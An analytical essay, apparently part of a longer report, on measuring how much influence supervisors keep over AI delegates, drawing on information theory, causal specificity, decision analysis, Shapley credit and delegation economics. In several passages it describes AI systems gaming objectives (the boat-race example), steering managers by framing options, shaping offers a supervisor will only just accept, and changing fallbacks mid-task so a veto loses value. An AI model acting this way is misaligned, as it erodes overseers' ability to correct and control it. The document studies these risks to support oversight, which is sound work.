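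The options on a menu must also lead to different results. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can attach a plan to each of several labelled buttons. To give a person as much power as possible, the robot should divide the possible goals into groups and find the plan that best serves each group. Four buttons that send the boat to different ports give its supervisor 2 bits, while four that all send it to the same port give 0. An AI agent that offers its supervisor four versions of one plan, all with the same result, also gives 0 bits.

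A supervisor who may only approve or reject has even fewer options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal from the behaviour.

### Who writes the list of goals?

The choice of which goals to list can change which delegate ranks higher. Suppose one autopilot can reach any of four ports and another can reach any of three islands. If each destination counts as one goal, the first gives its supervisor 2 bits and the second gives 1.58 bits. If the list instead distinguishes two beaches on each island, the second gives 2.58 bits and ranks higher, although neither autopilot has changed.

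Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem. Some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader, so a mistaken or manipulated list can distort the result. As one remedy, they consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose. But this brings back the difficulty that the list was supposed to solve. After three steps, the seven irrelevant switches can be in any of 64 arrangements, whereas the goal controls can leave the person in only five places. If every final arrangement is a goal, the switches again score higher, with 6 bits compared to 2.32 for the goal controls.

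Overlapping goals cause a different distortion. If the only possible outcome satisfies eight goals on the list, each has a probability of 1 and the person's individual power is 3 bits, even though they can't influence anything. The 2025 paper suggests a list on which every course of events satisfies exactly one goal. This prevents the error but excludes many ordinary lists, such as one that includes both a safe voyage and a quick one.

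Leaving goals out of the formula doesn't remove the need for assumptions about them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues prove in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that a form of empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward over a long enough period. But the proof assumes that the rewards people might care about are spread evenly over all possible states, which is false for the seven switches because nobody cares how they are set.

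A delegate's developer benefits from a list of goals that the delegate does well on. An AI system that maximised individual power would have a similar incentive if it could influence the list. Past requests are a more neutral source of goals, but they leave out whatever people never thought to ask for. It seems best for someone other than the delegate or its developer to set the list before any comparison, and then to check whether reasonable changes to it reverse the result. Differences between delegates on the same list are more informative than either delegate's score in bits.

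### One bit, whatever depends on it

Even a perfect list of attainable goals wouldn't show how much a choice matters. A person who can reliably choose between two AI systems to run a country's hospitals has 1 bit of individual power, the same as a person who can reliably choose between two fonts. Someone who can reliably choose among 16 fonts has 4 bits.

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting the options is the only way to rank menus that satisfies three conditions. First, all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. Second, adding another option to such a menu increases freedom. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, doesn't change which offers more.

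Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces this result mainly to the condition on single options. Under that condition, a person whose only option is a job they love is no freer than one whose only option is a job they hate. Even if the other two conditions are weakened, the measure can be little more than a count that stops at some maximum. Individual power has a similar condition built in, because relabeling the goals must not change its value.

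Counting matches how people use the word "freedom". In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. ran experiments in several countries and found that a large majority of participants ranked sets of options by size when judging freedom. The same participants used a variety of rules when judging welfare. The number of attainable goals may therefore be a reasonable measure of someone's range of choice but a poor measure of the effects of their choices.

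We could try to capture the importance of the hospital decision by listing its consequences as separate goals. Suppose each system would certainly have 1,000 consequences, none of them shared with the other. The person's sum is then 2,000, or 10.97 bits. A person who was assigned one system and had no choice would have a sum of 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so being able to choose still adds exactly 1 bit.

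Weighting the goals would make a difference. Heitzig and Potham mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, which would keep far-fetched goals from dominating the count but wouldn't make important ones count for more. Foster discusses weighting each option by its desirability. For the hospital decision, desirability weights would require a scale of value, which both empowerment and individual power were designed to avoid.

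## How can the size of a choice's effect be counted?

Most effects have many causes. A match lights because someone strikes it and because there is oxygen in the air. One way philosophers describe how such causes differ is by their causal specificity, which is measured in bits. Causal specificity explains a good deal about the relation between a supervisor and a delegate but, like the other bit counts, it can't distinguish a choice of hospital system from a choice of font. To tell those choices apart, we need to put a value on the outcomes.

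### The switch and the dial

To hear the news on the radio, you have to turn the radio on and tune it to the right station. The switch and the dial are both causes of what you hear. In 2010 the philosopher James Woodward used this example to show that causes can differ in how finely they control an effect. He called the dial the more specific cause because it selects among many stations, while the switch only determines whether you hear anything.

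Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues quantified this idea in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). Like empowerment, their measure is the mutual information between cause and effect when someone sets the cause from outside, so correlation alone doesn't count. If a family always boils the kettle when the news comes on the radio, a boiling kettle is a good sign that the news is on, but boiling it at another time won't bring on the news.

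Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, calculates the specificity of the switch and dial on a radio with eight stations. Suppose we set both at random. The radio is silent half the time and plays each station one time in sixteen, which gives 2.5 bits of uncertainty about the sound. If we know only the switch's setting, 3 bits of uncertainty remain when it is on and none when it is off, an average of 1.5. The switch's specificity is the difference, 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit. If we know only the dial's setting, we still don't know whether the radio is on, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the dial's specificity is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. With four stations, the switch and dial would each have 1 bit. With 32, the dial would have 2.5 bits, but the switch can never have more than 1.

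These figures depend on the fraction of the time the radio is on. If that fraction is p, the dial has 3p bits and the switch has the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

| Share of the time the radio is on | Dial | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.30 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50 per cent | 1.50 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 90 per cent | 2.70 bits | 0.47 bits |

The wiring is the same in every row, yet in the first row the switch is the more specific cause. This is why Griffiths and colleagues hold that specificity isn't well defined until we assign probabilities to the states of the cause. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities produce the highest score, whereas specificity can also use the ones found in practice.

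### Which possibilities count?

The choice of probabilities has contributed to a dispute about genes. Biologists often single out DNA as the cause that determines which proteins a cell makes. Cells also edit the genetic message before they use it, cutting out different pieces on different occasions. This editing, called alternative splicing, allows a single fruit-fly gene, DSCAM, to yield 38,016 different proteins. If all of them are equally likely, splicing has 15.2 bits of specificity. DNA has no specificity among the nerve cells of one fly's brain, because they all have the same DNA.

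In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber counts the changes that natural processes could produce with a reasonable probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally, rather than the variation that happens to exist in one population. Counting every physically possible sequence would also be a mistake. For a protein of 333 amino acids, roughly the average length, it would give DNA about 1,440 bits, but nearly all of those sequences code for proteins that no organism will ever make. With Weber's range, just two altered amino acids in such a protein are enough to give DNA 24.4 bits, which is more than splicing has.

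DNA therefore has 0, 24 or 1,440 bits, depending on which changes we count. The score of a supervisor who can type any instruction, but in practice gives one of a dozen, also depends on which alternatives we count. Weber's middle range seems the most sensible for such cases, because it includes orders the supervisor might well have given and excludes absurd ones. The score still isn't objective, because somebody has to judge what might well have happened, as they do when they choose a reference distribution.

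### A switch that grows a head

A cause with very few settings can have a very large effect. In a developing embryo, the presence of one protein can be enough to start the formation of an entire body part. In the classic experiment, in 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells, rather than a single protein, into a salamander egg, which grew into an embryo with two heads. Later experiments showed that the neighbouring cells were already able to build a head and that the transplant had only triggered this ability, though biologists had at first supposed that it supplied the instructions. Biologists call a cause permissive if it only triggers an existing ability, and instructive if it supplies the instructions.

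Woodward suggested that permissive causes might just be the less specific ones. Calcott uses an imaginary device called a Waddington box, an upright board with pins, to argue that it is more complicated than that. A ball goes into one of two slots at the top, bounces down between the pins and lands in one of four buckets. With some pin layouts, each slot leads to a different bucket, so the slots work as a reliable switch. With others, both slots lead to the same bucket, so the choice of slot has no effect.

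Calcott simulated 3,306,664 pin layouts. On average, the slot has 0.67 bits of specificity for the bucket and the pins have 0.26, so in a direct comparison the choice between two slots scores higher than the choice among more than three million layouts. But the pins also determine what each slot does. The layouts produce 5,683 different relationships between slots and buckets, and the pins have 8.2 bits of specificity for these relationships. A radio dial would need more than 256 stations to match that. Calcott therefore treats the two causes as a hierarchy, in which the pins set up the switch and the slot operates it.

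Delegation works the same way, in that the supervisor chooses an option and the people who built the delegate have already shaped what follows from each one. In the earlier example of a button that opens or closes a thousand doors, the person who pressed the button and the person who wired it controlled different things, so asking which of them had more influence is a poor question.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, defends the direct comparison. Bourrat points out that "specific" can also mean how close a relationship comes to one cause for one effect. Smoking is not specific in this sense, since it causes several diseases and lung cancer has several causes. Bourrat scores this from 0 (perfectly one-to-one) to 1 (not at all one-to-one). The eight-station radio's switch scores 0.6 and its dial 0.625. With 16 stations, the switch scores 0.67 and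 the dial 0.6, so the dial is now more specific in both senses. Bourrat proposes to call a cause permissive when it is less specific than its rivals in both senses.

However, input/output devices like the radio are too simple to settle the argument. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott replies that the radio doesn't represent what first interested biologists, which was how a simple trigger could have such a complex result. Calcott also sees no reason to merge the two meanings, range of influence and one-to-one mapping. DNA has a huge range of influence but is far from one-to-one, because different sequences can have the same product. For delegation, the hierarchy is the more useful of the two approaches, since a delegate's design changes the effects of the supervisor's choices.

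Ferreira Ruiz (2021) argues in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* that even the first meaning combines two things, the number of possibilities and how tightly causes and effects are connected. An ordinary switch has the fewest possibilities and the tightest connection, so we could call it either minimally or maximally specific. Quite different devices can also have the same score. A switch with two settings and two results has 1 bit. So does a control with four settings that produce only two results between them, and so does a device with two settings, each of which leads at random to one of two results that the other setting never produces.

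Causes also differ in ways that have little to do with specificity. Weber, in *Coherent Causal Control*, lists several, such as whether a cause works under a wide range of conditions and whether its effect can be undone. Weber adds whether a cause makes many processes work together. After a meal, insulin causes various organs to take up sugar, the liver and muscles to store it, and the body to make fat and stop breaking it down, since doing both at once would make no sense. Similarly, a supervisor who only says yes to a plan can set dozens of people to work on tasks that fit together.

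These distinctions describe how a cause is connected to its effects but not how much those effects matter, so a switch that starts a hospital's ventilators can have the same profile as one that starts a fountain.

### Lives instead of bits

Decision analysis, a set of methods for comparing options when the results are uncertain, does put a value on effects. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and weights it by its probability:

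expected value of an option = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value).

The stakes of a choice are then the difference in expected value between the best option and the worst.

In an invented example, a health official must choose between two computer systems for triage, the job of deciding which patients to treat first. Of the next 1,000 critically ill patients, one system would save 900 and the other 700. A clerk is choosing among 1,024 layouts for the admission form. The best layout would save at most one more life than the worst, by preventing a fatal mistake.

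| | Range of choice | Stakes | Stakes per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1 bit | 200 lives | 200 lives |
| Clerk | 10 bits | 1 life at most | 0.1 lives at most |

The clerk's influence is ten times the official's when counted in bits. Counting lives is surely closer to what most people mean when they ask whose decision matters more, and by that measure the official's influence is at least two hundred times the clerk's.

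The last column is leverage, the stakes relative to the input. It is at least 2,000 times as high for the official, but leverage per bit can mislead because it rises as the choice becomes more predictable. If everyone is 99 per cent sure which system the official will pick, the choice has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and its leverage rises to about 2,500 lives per bit. Leverage per hour of work avoids this problem but may rank people differently. If the official spends 400 hours evaluating the systems and the clerk spends two hours on the form, they could both have a leverage of half a life per hour. Stating the stakes and the input separately is therefore safer.

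Stakes and bits also respond differently to errors. Suppose an assistant passes on the official's decision but gets it wrong one time in ten. The information that gets through falls from 1 bit to 0.53, a loss of almost half. Choosing the better system now saves 880 patients on average and choosing the worse one saves 720, so the stakes fall from 200 lives to 160, a loss of only a fifth. (The same weighting by probability applies to voters, whose stakes depend on the chance that one vote decides the election.)

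The definition can overstate the stakes, because the worst option may be one that nobody would choose. If the official could also send every patient home, in which case only 100 would survive, the stakes would rise to 800 lives. Weber's rule about genes helps here too. If we leave out options the official had no real chance of picking, the stakes fall back to 200 lives.

### Choosing well

High stakes don't make someone good at choosing. Suppose that at the outset either system is equally likely to be the better one. An official who tosses a coin will save 800 patients on average. One who always recognises the better system will save 900. One who is right 80 per cent of the time will save

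0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 700 = 860,

which is 60 more than the coin toss, out of a possible 100. In general, an official who is right with probability q gains 200 × (q − ½) lives.

| How the official chooses | Range of choice | Stakes | Average gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 1 bit | 200 lives | 0 |
| Right 80 per cent of the time | 1 bit | 200 lives | 60 lives |
| Always right | 1 bit | 200 lives | 100 lives |
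| Right 20 per cent of the time | 1 bit | 200 lives | −60 lives |

The official in the last row might be relying on a salesperson's misleading figures. All four people have the same range of choice and the same stakes, so neither measure shows which of them is steering the outcome.

Mutual information can't distinguish the skilled official from the misled one, just as goal revelation couldn't detect swapped controls. The mutual information between an official's choice and which system is better is 0.28 bits whether the official is right 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

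Extra information can also be worthless. Decision analysts define the value of information as how much it improves the expected result. Suppose the official has good reason to be 80 per cent sure that the first system is better, then consults an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the official still picks the first system. If the adviser disagrees, the odds become even, so the official has no reason to switch. The adviser has supplied 0.18 bits about which system is better without increasing the expected number of patients saved. If the adviser were right 95 per cent of the time, the official would follow the advice whether or not it favoured the first system, and would save an average of 890 patients instead of 860.

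Someone who reviews a delegate's plans may know a lot and have the power to reject any of them, yet add no value if nothing they could discover would justify a rejection. It makes sense to improve the reviewer's information when doing so could plausibly change the decision.

### Dividing the credit

The official's choice of the better system, the work of whoever designed it, and the system's daily sorting of patients all helped save the extra 200 lives. Suppose all three were necessary, so that without any one of them the hospital would use the other system and save 700 patients.

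Lawyers often use the but-for test, which asks whether something would have happened but for a particular person's action. Without the official there would have been no extra survivors, so the official gets credit for all 200. The same reasoning gives 200 to the designer and 200 to the system. Each answer is right by itself, but they add up to 600 lives when only 200 were saved.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 that avoids this double counting. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and credit each with the improvement that occurs when they join. Then average over every possible order. With three contributors there are six orders. Nothing improves until the last one arrives, and each is last in two of the six, so each gets

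(2/6) × 200 ≈ 67 lives.

The shares add up to the total. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never improves the result gets nothing.

The two rules differ more when someone is replaceable. Suppose a deputy would have chosen the same system if the official had been ill. Under the but-for test, the official now gets no credit. Under Shapley's rule with four contributors, the official and the deputy get about 17 lives each, and the designer and the system get about 83 each. It seems right that a replaceable official should get less, but odd that the deputy gets the same credit as the official for a decision the deputy never had to make.

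The shares also depend on how the contributors are listed. If the designer was really a team of five, all of them indispensable, there are seven contributors and the official's share falls from 67 lives to 29. If the system is treated as part of the designer's work, there are only two contributors and the official's share rises to 100. This second change also raises the total credited to people from 133 lives to 200. The facts about the hospital are the same in every version, so anyone who wants to make an official look powerful, or a machine look harmless, can do so by choosing a suitable list.

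Often the effect doesn't need to be divided among the people involved. A ministry deciding how carefully to appoint the official should use the full 200 lives, because all of them depend on the decision, however important the designer was. Shares are needed only to add up the influence of several people, and the list of people should be settled before anyone sees the results.

### Compared with what, and on whose scale?

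The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Suppose that if the hospital had bought neither system, nurses would have sorted the patients by hand and saved 850. An official who picks the better system saves 50 more lives than the nurses would have, 100 more than a coin toss between the systems would on average, and 200 more than the worse system would. All three figures are correct for the same decision. The stakes are less open to this objection, since the two systems differ by 200 lives whatever the nurses would have done, but the baseline starts to matter when we turn stakes into credit.

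When patients differ in life expectancy, the choice of value scale can change which system ranks higher. If the 900 survivors under the first system would live another 5 years on average, and the 700 under the second another 8, the first system saves 4,500 years of life and the second saves 5,600, so the second is better by that measure even though it saves fewer lives. An official who was right 80 per cent of the time when counting lives is right only 20 per cent of the time when counting years of life.

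Individual power avoids such arguments by giving every goal on its list equal weight. The stakes measure can't avoid them, but its values are explicit, so people who disagree about them can each do the calculation with their own. They will often rank the choices the same way. The official's choice makes a difference of 200 lives on one scale and 1,100 years of life on the other, while the clerk's makes a difference of one life at most. Two people can therefore disagree about which system to buy and still agree that the official's decision is more important.

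Choices that affect different kinds of value are harder to compare. To compare the hospital official with someone who decides whether to preserve a forest, we would have to say how many lives a forest is worth, which many people would refuse to do. In such cases it may be better to leave the two choices unranked than to give them a false common unit.

### Luck and skill

The outcome of a single decision isn't enough to tell whether an official was skilled or lucky. If the official picks the better system by tossing a coin, 900 patients survive, the same number as if the official had picked it after a year of studying the evidence.

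A longer record helps, but slowly. Over ten such decisions, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time will make eight good choices on average. Someone who decides by tossing a coin will make eight or more about 5.5 per cent of the time, so among 200 officials who did this, around eleven would have records at least that good. High-level choices are especially hard to judge this way because people make so few of them, and an official may choose a triage system only twice in a career.

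It is often more informative to ask what the official would have done if the facts had been different. A skilled official would have chosen the other system if it had been better. The coin-tosser would have made the same choice, and so would someone who always buys from the same company.

### Information that keeps a bird alive

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert developed a measure based on a question of this kind. They wanted to separate semantic information, which a system uses to continue to exist, from correlations that don't affect whether it does. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, which later applied their approach, notes that no formal theory of semantic information is widely accepted yet.

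In this method, the analyst scrambles the correlations between a system and its surroundings, lets events run for a set time, and compares how well the system maintains itself with and without the scrambling. The difference is the value of the information in those correlations. In an example from the University of Rochester, somebody moves a bird far from its usual surroundings. Eventually the bird has no useful information about where it is, and its chances of survival plummet. Moving a pebble the same distance has no such effect, because the pebble wasn't using information.

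Suppose a bird's state is correlated with ten independent yes-or-no facts about a wood, but only one of them, which side the food is on, affects its survival. Scrambling its correlations with the other nine would not change its chance of surviving. By an ordinary count the bird has 10 bits of information about the wood, but only 1 bit is semantic, meaning that the bird's survival depends on it.

We can apply the same procedure to the official by counting patients saved instead of the bird's survival. Scrambling the link between the official's choice and the facts turns a choice that is right 80 per cent of the time into a coin toss. The average number of patients saved falls from 860 to 800, a difference of 60 lives, as before. This gives a clear baseline for informed steering. It also deals with luck, because the calculation averages over everything that could have happened, so an official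 who tosses a coin gets no credit even if the toss turns out well. In practice, though, we need to know how the official would have chosen in other circumstances, which we can't learn from a single decision.

The other objections remain. Survival is itself a scale of value, and it is too narrow to measure the effect of a choice between two good schools. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula is narrower still. It uses the negative of the entropy of a system's state to measure how far the system stays within a small range of states. Living things have to keep their temperature and chemistry within limits, but a frozen carcass also stays in a small range of states, so a high score doesn't guarantee that anything is alive.

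The analyst also has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The triage decision has no value if the system is the official, who will survive either way, but it may have a great deal if the system is the group of patients. The analyst therefore has to choose whose survival counts instead of who is on the list of contributors, and that choice gives no way to split the credit between the official and the designer.

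The result also depends on the time span. A bird's memory of where it has stored food for the winter has no measured value in a test that runs only through the summer.

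## When does setting the goal or approving the plan decide the outcome?

The health official in the earlier example chose between two triage systems that differed by 200 lives. Suppose the official's staff had examined ten systems, dropped eight and written a report recommending one of the remaining two. The official would still have the right to choose, but would probably approve whichever system the report recommended. A supervisor can therefore make the final choice in a high-stakes decision and hardly affect the outcome.

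### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board, the board over the top executives, and the executives over the divisions. But those with formal authority often approve what the level below them proposes, because they don't know enough to do better.

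In their model, a supervisor and a delegate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be disastrous, so neither will pick one at random. The supervisor's favourite project is worth B to the supervisor. The delegate may prefer a different one, worth αB to the supervisor on average, where α is a fraction that measures how closely their interests agree. By making an effort, the supervisor has a probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the delegate has a probability e.

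An informed supervisor picks their own favourite. If only the delegate is informed, the delegate proposes the project they like best, and the supervisor accepts it because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the supervisor therefore expects to gain

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers cases in which the supervisor makes the decision, and the second covers cases in which the supervisor only approves what the delegate has decided.

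The delegate's research is wasted whenever the supervisor overrules them, so the delegate puts in less effort as E rises. For example, suppose B is 100 points, α is 0.8, and the delegate's chance of being informed is always 1 − E.

| Chance that the supervisor is informed | Chance that the delegate is informed | Share of projects the delegate decides | Supervisor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
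| 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 80 points |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 70 points |
| 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 100 points |

A supervisor who is informed half the time does worse than one who knows nothing, because a quarter of the time nobody has a project to suggest. A supervisor may therefore sensibly give up real authority to get better results. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisations give supervisors more subordinates than they can properly oversee, because an overloaded supervisor can believably promise not to interfere. Urgency has a similar effect, since a supervisor does less checking before approving a project that will become obsolete sooner.

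Formal authority can still be useful to an uninformed supervisor. If one of the possible proposals would harm the supervisor, they can refuse to approve any proposal until the delegate proves it isn't the harmful one. This works only if the supervisor can verify the evidence, for example by rerunning software tests.

The model's account of effort applies to AI only if a system behaves strategically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that such a system might respond to what it expects its supervisor to know and to how often the supervisor has intervened before. They call this speculative. The model's account of information applies even without strategic behavior, because a perfectly obedient delegate still gains real authority if it knows more than the person approving its work.

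In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that an AI system can gain real authority over managers by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs. Park used 20 business scenarios, each with two options, to test how readily models change their recommendations. An open-weight Llama model became much less flexible after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. It often kept its recommendation even when the context gave a legitimate reason to change it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, although Park had no versions from before alignment training to compare them with.

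Park measures how far a model's behaviour must diverge from its default to reverse a recommendation. Converted to bits, the shift to an even split is 0.74 bits for a model that recommends one option 90 per cent of the time, and 4 bits for one that recommends it 99.9 per cent of the time. Some of this resistance is deliberate, to protect against harmful advice. But a manager who relies on the recommendation is partly following the developer's choice, even if the manager wrote the prompt.

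### Take it or leave it

A supervisor who knows everything can still have little influence if they can only accept or reject a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local votes on public spending. An official who wants a large budget proposes a figure, and the voters say yes or no. If they say no, a fallback set by law takes effect.

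With a single approver, we can put the possible outcomes on a number line. The approver's ideal is 0, the proposer's is −10, and each prefers outcomes closer to their ideal. If the fallback is 10, the proposer asks for −10. The approver accepts because −10 and 10 are equally far from 0 and, as in the original model, the approver accepts when indifferent. If the fallback is 2, the approver would reject anything below −2, so the proposer asks for −2.

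| Fallback | What the approver would accept | Outcome | What the right to say no gains the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 to 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 0 | Only 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column compares the outcome with −10, which the proposer would choose if nobody could object. The approver's choice carries at most one bit of information in every row, but the right to make it doesn't change the outcome in the first row and changes it by 10 in the last.

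Calculating the stakes when the proposal arrives would miss this difference. In every row, the proposer has left the approver indifferent between yes and no, so the stakes are zero on the approver's own scale. The right to say no affects the outcome earlier, by stopping the proposer from asking for more.

School boards in Oregon could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, and the limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916. In many districts the limit was zero, so voters who rejected the board's proposal risked having no school budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal used the model to predict that districts with low limits would have larger budgets than similar districts with high ones. They proposed this as a test but didn't report a result. They also warned that zero-base budgeting, in which public programmes have to justify their whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies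 it was meant to restrain, because legislators who can't let an important programme end may have to accept an inflated budget for it.

In these cases the law sets the fallback, but an AI agent can change the fallback while working, even as a side effect. If the agent has already converted half a database to a new format, rejecting the rest of its plan may leave a system that doesn't work. A supervisor can preserve the value of a veto by reviewing the plan before the agent starts and keeping a working copy of the old version.

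### Amendments and real alternatives

If the approver can amend the proposal freely, the outcome is 0, the approver's ideal, whatever the fallback. But amending usually takes work. If that work is as bad for the approver as moving 3 units away from their ideal, the proposer can ask for −3 and the approver will accept. The right to amend therefore acts like a better fallback, but the approver's time and knowledge limit how much better.

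Asking for alternatives helps if they come from someone with different aims. Suppose the fallback is 10 and a second proposer's ideal is 6. If both proposers can keep revising their offers, each will offer something slightly closer to 0 than the other's last offer, until the approver gets 0. If the second proposer's ideal is −4, they can offer −4 and win, because the first doesn't want to offer anything closer to 0. If the first proposer supplies all the alternatives, they can list 11 and 12 alongside −10 and still get −10. Three plans from one AI system may similarly share a bias, so a supervisor learns more from a plan that another system or a person drew up independently.

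The approver also does better when the proposer doesn't know what they will reject. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies this case. Suppose the fallback is now 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the approver's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between them. Let the proposer's loss be the square of the distance between the outcome and 1. The best single proposal is 2/3, which gives an average loss of 0.41. If the proposer instead lets the approver choose anything from 0 to 1, the average loss falls to 0.33, because the approver no longer rejects the offer. The approver then gets exactly what they want, even though the proposer set the range of options.

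This generosity disappears when the proposer has little fear of a veto. Kartik and colleagues find that the approver gets fewer options when the approver's preferences are more likely to be close to the proposer's. A delegate that had learned from hundreds of past decisions exactly what a supervisor would tolerate could also replace the menu with a single offer that the supervisor would only just accept.

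### Goals that leave gaps

Someone who sets the goal acts first, so they aren't limited to accepting or rejecting the delegate's plan. But a goal leaves most of the details for the delegate to fill in.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party should do in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing more clauses takes time and money, and courts can't check some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so gaps are normal and largely unavoidable.

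In one example, OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game. The designers expected that a system pursuing points would also race. Instead, it scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the course. The designers had chosen the objective freely and the system pursued it successfully, but the objective didn't include what they cared about.

A goal can leave much of the outcome open, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a supervisor cares about 20 independent yes-or-no features of a result, and the goal specifies three of them. Then 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations of the other 17 features satisfy the goal. If the delegate guesses each of those features correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets all 17 right only 42 per cent of the time.

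People fill gaps in a contract with laws and customs it doesn't mention. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract pays only for moving boxes. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently. The paper therefore recommends building systems that can consult the norms of the society around them. Language models learn many such norms from human writing and would probably avoid the vase, but a delegate can't learn from general norms which of two acceptable results a particular supervisor prefers.

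Adding more precise targets can worsen the overall result. Paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores encourages them to spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a supervisor who strongly rewards an AI agent for speed may get lower quality if no target covers it. Weaker rewards for the measurable part of a job sometimes produce a better result overall.

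### How much freedom to allow

A supervisor can also set limits on the delegate's decision and let the delegate choose within them. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the best limits for a simple case in 1984, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates the result. In that case, only the delegate knows the facts, and the delegate always wants a decision that is higher than the supervisor's ideal by a known amount, the bias.

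Suppose a department needs a budget of between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Only its manager knows the right figure, and the manager always wants 10 more. The best rule is to let the manager spend any amount up to 90. This cap affects the manager's spending when the department needs more than 80. The cap belongs at 90 because that is the best single figure when the supervisor knows only that the need lies between 80 and 100. In general, the best cap is 100 minus the extra amount the manager wants.

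To compare this rule with others, let the supervisor's loss be the square of the error in the budget.

| Manager's bias | Loss if the supervisor fixes the budget at 50 | Loss if the manager decides freely | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 833 | 100 | 90 | 87 |
| 30 | 833 | 900 | 70 | 540 |
| 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 50 | 833 |

With a bias of 10, the cap adds little to the benefit of using the manager's knowledge. With a bias of 30, letting the manager decide freely is worse than ignoring what the manager knows, but a cap still makes delegation worthwhile. With a bias of 50, the cap leaves the manager no useful freedom. The supervisor should therefore allow more freedom when the two parties' aims are closer.

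A cap isn't always the best rule. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which only two situations can occur. In terms of the budget, the supervisor's ideal is 40 when the manager wants 50, and 90 when the manager wants 100. The supervisor should allow only 40 and 90, and forbid the amounts in between. The manager will then choose 40 in the first situation and 90 in the second, which gives the supervisor full control over the outcome without knowing which situation has occurred.

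Jia shows that if the supervisor knows only the average of what the manager might want, the best protection against the worst case is to draw the cap at random and announce it before the manager chooses. But this result, like Holmström's, assumes that the supervisor knows the bias and that it never changes. Supervisors of AI systems rarely know the bias or whether it will change. Limits on spending or access are still useful to them, but they can't use the formula to set those limits.

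### Advice that changes the adviser's instructions

So far the supervisor's judgement has been independent of the delegate, but an AI system that gives advice can influence the judgement that is supposed to direct it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only send messages.

In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The probability changes from round to round:

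next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and is still free to ignore every message.

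Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this situation:

- It shouldn't depend on assumed probabilities for what people might want.
- It should measure the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of having good ones.
- It should give the adviser no power if its messages have no effect, and as much as a system that acts directly if the person always obeys.
- It should let us express the person's loss of power as a single number.

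Empowerment doesn't meet the last requirement, because a fall in bits doesn't show how much less a person can get of what they value. Oberman instead measures the value that a person can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says, if they don't use the adviser's messages to form their own plans.

The main result is that, whatever the person's goals, this guaranteed value never rises as reliance grows and can fall, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Suppose a person earns one point in each round by doing a worthwhile task. If they follow the advice half the time, they can guarantee only half a point per round, because the adviser could recommend something worthless. If the adviser always recommends the worthwhile task, they still earn one point per round, but the guarantee remains half a point. The measure therefore detects dependence even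 when that dependence does no harm.

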